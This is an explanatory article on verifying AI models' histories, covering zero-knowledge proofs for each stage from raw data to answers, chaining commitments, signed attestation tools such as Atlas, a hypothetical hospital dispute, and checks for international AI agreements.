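A customer with proof that certain weights produced an answer may still want to know what data the developer used and how the model performed in testing. That requires evidence from every stage of the model's life, all linked to the same model. Balan and colleagues divide this life into six stages. They call turning raw files into a training set "extraction and analysis". In the table, "prototype" means that researchers have working code but no regular service uses it.

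| Stage | Claim | Tool | Maturity in late 2026 | Whom the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | These files came from these sources, unaltered | Signatures, C2PA manifests, Merkle trees | Deployed for some cameras and image generators; absent for most web text | The makers of the signing devices and software |
| Extraction and analysis | The stated filters and conversions turn the raw data into this training set | Signed records; proofs for a few operations | Signed records: prototype. Proofs of a whole cleaning run: absent | Whoever cleaned the data |
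| Training | The stated procedure, data and starting weights give these finished weights | Proof of training, or re-running | Prototype, for small models and fine-tuning | Whoever vouches for the data and the starting weights |
| Evaluation | The committed model got this score | Proofs of the answers and the score | Prototype | Whoever chose the test |
| Inference | These weights are the ones in use | Signature on downloaded weights; proof of inference for an API | Signatures: deployed. Proofs for language models: prototype | The signer, or whoever vouches for the commitment |
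| Unlearning | The developer removed this data by the agreed procedure | Proof of unlearning | Prototype, for small models | Whoever judged that the procedure makes a model forget, and the operator, who has to retire the old copy |

Inference is the most advanced of the stages that need zero-knowledge proofs, but nobody seems to sell such proofs for large models yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four vendors in September, found none that offered them as a product and rated the technique "Requires R&D". FlashProve came out two months later, but only as research code. Proofs for small models are further along. Allen and colleagues describe a lending platform, Qiro, that runs credit-risk models on borrowers' data and posts proofs on a blockchain so that investors can check which model produced a score. Qiro uses the ezkl library, which in 2025 Balan and colleagues considered unready for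 production.

The prototypes can also perform worse when people other than their developers run them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran six proof systems for *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. DeepProve's 7-billion-weight model failed in every configuration they tried. VeriLoRA worked, but a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model took 327 seconds. Its developers had reported roughly 250, perhaps under different settings.

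### Joining one stage to the next

A proof of training shows that some set of hidden weights came from a dataset, and a proof of inference shows that some set of hidden weights produced an answer. Taken separately, the two proofs could be about different models.

The remedy is to have each stage commit to its output and the next stage use that same commitment for its input. If a stage applies the program $F$ to an input $a$ and gets $b$, its proof covers three statements:

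$$b = F(a), \quad C_{\text{in}} = \mathrm{Com}(a; r), \quad C_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{Com}(b; s).$$

The random values $r$ and $s$ hide $a$ and $b$. The verifier checks the proof for each stage and confirms that $C_{\text{out}}$ from one stage equals $C_{\text{in}}$ for the next. A developer that trained one model and served another would have to open the same commitment to two sets of weights, which the binding property rules out.

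Balan and colleagues prefer separate proofs to a single proof of everything. A single proof would need a new design for each type of model and data, and the provider would have to prove the training again with every answer. Proof systems that suit training may also be slow at inference. With separate proofs, an auditor can check the training proof once, and users need to check only the proofs of their own answers.

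For fine-tuning, Akgül and colleagues use a single proof to connect the digests of the starting weights, the finished weights, the dataset and the data policy. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a prompt and its reply directly to a committed dataset. Its proof also covers the difference between the base model's weights and the fine-tuned ones. It doesn't prove every training step, so it is probably weaker evidence that the dataset caused that difference.

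The chain branches after training, because evaluation and inference both start from the finished weights. Unlearning produces new weights with a new commitment, and the old test scores don't apply to them. Balan and colleagues say that users of the unlearning system by Eisenhofer and colleagues have to check every later update to make sure their data hasn't returned, and can't confirm that the provider serves the updated model. An inference proof that used the new commitment would let them confirm which model is served.

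A link can be missing even when the software appears to work. Xia and colleagues found that a reworked version of the zkLLM code rejected shortened weight files but still accepted a proof when they changed only the weights' values. The code never connected those values to the claim being proved, so a commitment to the weights would have been useless.

### Three digests for the same weights

The rule works only if both stages commit to the weights in the same way, and existing tools don't. A signed release contains a hash of each file, an auditor may have a Merkle root that covers the weights in smaller pieces, and an inference proof uses a polynomial commitment to the weights as whole numbers. These values look unrelated even if they all come from the same model.

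Suppose a model has two weights, 0.37 and −1.25. In a common 16-bit format, the file stores them as the four bytes `bd 3e a0 bf`, and a file hash covers those bytes. A Merkle tree might hash each weight separately and then combine the digests. With a scale of 0.01, the inference prover converts the weights to 37 and −125 and commits to a polynomial with those values. Nobody can tell from the published file hash, Merkle root and polynomial commitment alone whether they belong to the same model.

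A *proof of equality*, such as the one in Artemis, can restore the link between two commitments by showing that they contain the same numbers, without opening either. The proof is simpler if the commitments don't have to hide their contents. Lycklama and colleagues note that ezkl leaves out the random values used for hiding and can then make the link with almost no extra work.

Equality isn't enough for the file hash, because the numbers themselves have changed. Every weight between 0.365 and 0.375 becomes 37, so many different files lead to the same whole numbers. The developer has to prove the conversion as well:

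$$H(w) = h, \quad q = \mathrm{round}(w/S), \quad C = \mathrm{Com}(q; s).$$

Here $w$ is the original weights, $h$ the signed hash, $S$ the scale and $q$ the converted weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, checking the rounding might take several hundred billion lookups, about as many as *Sable* needs for one long text. Checking the hash is harder. The file would be 800 gigabytes, and SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so the proof would have to cover 12.5 billion steps of a function known to be hard to prove. The developer would need to do this only once per release.

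This gap is easier to fix if someone else may see the weights. Anyone can hash an open model's file, repeat the conversion and recompute the commitment. If the model is secret, an auditor can do the same in private and sign a statement that the values match, but users then have to trust the auditor on this.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by using one proof system throughout. Balan and colleagues point to ZkAudit, whose training and inference proofs connect directly. In 2025, they knew of no complete pipeline from raw data to answer. The systems that Xia and colleagues list in November 2026 each still cover a single kind of task.

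### Data cleaning has the least support

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) sorted 17 research papers by the machine-learning stages they covered. Twelve dealt with inference, four with training, four with measuring a deployed model's performance and only two with data and its preparation, with some papers counted under more than one stage.

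To clean the data, the developer selects which raw files to keep, for example by removing duplicates, pornography or copyrighted pictures, and then converts the remaining files into numbers that the model can read. Even the conversion can be awkward to prove, because a photograph with a C2PA signature is usually a compressed JPEG, and the proof has to cover decompressing it into the pixels used in training.

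Selection is harder because the developer has to account for what it left out. Suppose it commits to the raw files and the cleaned set with two Merkle roots. It must show that every cleaned item came from a raw file, and that it applied the stated filter to every raw file, including those it dropped. Otherwise it could drop any file it liked and claim the filter had removed it. Removing duplicates also requires comparisons between files, so the developer can't prove its decision about each file separately.

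Many filters are AI models. Balan and colleagues suggest proving each filtering decision with a proof of inference and combining the proofs. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, one GPU would need about 290 years to prove the filtering of a trillion tokens. Developers normally use much smaller models as filters, which should greatly reduce that time, but the proofs would still add computing time for every new dataset.

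Researchers have built proofs that some of the individual operations were done correctly. ezDPS covers noise removal, normalisation and a standard method for reducing the number of features, and another project covers filtering, sorting and joining tables. Both fall far short of covering the cleaning of a language model's training data, so developers who want to document that cleaning have to rely on signed records.

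### What organisations use instead

Makers of ordinary software also need to trace a product that passes through many parties, and they do so with a chain of signed attestations. As with a signed model, believing each claim requires trusting its signer.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the main formats. With in-toto, a project's owner specifies who may carry out each step and in what order, and a checker can then compare the signed records with that plan. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a format for recording how a file was built, along with increasingly strict rules for protecting the build. Developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning. An *AI bill of materials* lists a model's components, such as the software it depends on. It helps a company find every product that contains a faulty component, but someone has to vouch that the list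 is complete.

These records can be linked in the same way as proofs, with each record repeating the file hash from the previous step. CoSAI recommends computing one root hash for a whole model so that all the documents can refer to it. Its guidance describes three levels of maturity: signing the model, chaining signatures from one model to the next, and adding detailed records that software can check against a company's policy. A buyer with strict rules may get a model from a supplier that has signed only the finished files, in which case the history before that signature is missing.

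Atlas, a framework from Intel's research laboratories, automates the record-keeping. Software beside the training system works as follows:

1. It hashes every dataset, model and program that enters a step, and checks their earlier records.
2. The step runs in a protected area of the processor, using Intel's TDX technology.
3. The software hashes the outputs and signs a record of what happened with a key generated inside the protected area.
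4. It includes the hashes of the input records in the new one, so that a checker can follow the chain back to the original data.
5. It sends the record to a public log, a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor.

The prototype stores its records as C2PA manifests. Intel's researchers tested it while fine-tuning two fairly small language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results, and report that it added less than 8% to training time. They call these tests preliminary, and nobody seems to have repeated them on a large model.

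That overhead is tiny compared with a zero-knowledge proof's, and Atlas can cover data cleaning as easily as training because it records whatever program runs. But it relies on the hardware being secure. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the chips have no known vulnerabilities and exclude physical attacks, but researchers have since used cheap devices to extract keys from Intel's system and forge its reports. The prototype's attestation also centres on the main processor, while large models train mostly on GPUs. Atlas also can't record work a developer did elsewhere before the first step.

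### One disputed answer

Suppose an invented company, Corvane, fine-tunes an open model to answer nurses' questions about medicines, and a hospital pays to use it. Corvane keeps the finished weights secret. The release has these records:

| Step | Record | Who checks it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A medical publisher signs the Merkle root of 200,000 drug leaflets | Corvane | The publisher's signature |
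| Cleaning | Corvane signs a statement listing that root, the hash of its cleaning program and the root of the 150,000 leaflets it kept | An auditor | Corvane's word |
| Training | Corvane proves that fine-tuning the open model on the cleaned leaflets gives the weights in commitment $C_1$ | The auditor | A proof |
| Conversion | The auditor inspects the weights and signs a statement that $C_2$, the commitment for inference proofs, holds the converted version of the same model | The hospital | The auditor's word |
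| Evaluation | Corvane proves the score of the model in $C_2$ on questions chosen after it published $C_2$ | The auditor | A proof |
| Answer | Corvane signs a receipt with the request number, prompt, reply and $C_2$, and supplies a proof on request | The hospital | A signature, then a proof |

One day the model gives a nurse a maximum dose that the publisher halved two years ago. The hospital suspects that Corvane switched to a cheaper model, so it asks for a proof of the answer. The proof verifies against $C_2$, the commitment to the model that the auditor tested. If the hospital trusts the auditor's conversion statement, it can trace $C_2$ back to $C_1$ and then, through the training proof, to the cleaned leaflets.

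The hospital now wonders whether an outdated leaflet was among them. Corvane's program was supposed to remove such leaflets, but the only evidence that it did is Corvane's signed statement, so this is the first unproved step between the data and the answer.

The auditor can get the raw leaflets from the publisher, rerun the cleaning program and compare the new Merkle root with the one Corvane signed. If the roots differ and the program always gives the same output for the same input, Corvane signed a false statement and the hospital can hold Corvane to account. If they match, the auditor can check the cleaned set for the outdated leaflet, which would show that the program missed it if it is there.

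If the leaflet isn't there, the wrong dose may have come from the open model, which learned from text that none of these records cover, or the model may have made a mistake. In either case, every record would be valid despite the wrong answer.

### Customers, auditors and states

The hospital needs evidence about one answer, and its staff must be able to check that evidence without special hardware or access to the model. The hospital doesn't need to see the training data unless something goes wrong.

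Auditors need access to things that the public can't see. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how a developer built its model. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented methods for running tests without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer. Auditors can also help when a proof would reveal a secret architecture. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proof privately and issue a public certificate.

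An auditor may arrive months after the event, so the developer has to keep records that it can't rewrite. Xia and colleagues propose committing to intermediate results during the computation and proving only the parts that someone later asks about.

States that sign an agreement to limit AI need something more: evidence that nobody has left anything out. A rival could supply flawless proofs about ten declared models and train an eleventh in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four parts for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months:

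- check that the declared training and use of models really happened as described;
- check that those models, data and programs follow the agreed rules;
- check that known data centres did no other large-scale AI work;
- check that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Proofs of training and inference could help check that declarations are accurate, and proofs of evaluation could help show that models follow the rules, but none of these proofs can reveal a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 99% of the time but a secret data centre only 30% of the time, the state would build the data centre, and the agreement would be only about 30% reliable.

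Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to intercept the data they exchange and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These three could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work. The technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers solve many open problems.

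States also have to assume a much stronger opponent than a hospital does. *AViD Workshop 2026* says signed reports from chips are probably not enough on their own if a hostile state controls the data centre. Power sensors offer separate evidence, and their coarse readings reveal less about a rival's models. Baker also proposed at the workshop that tests of the chips' memory, including cryptographic proofs that a machine has erased it, be used to establish what a data centre is doing. Inspectors could learn something about a machine from such a test even if its owner had never declared a model, dataset or answer to check.
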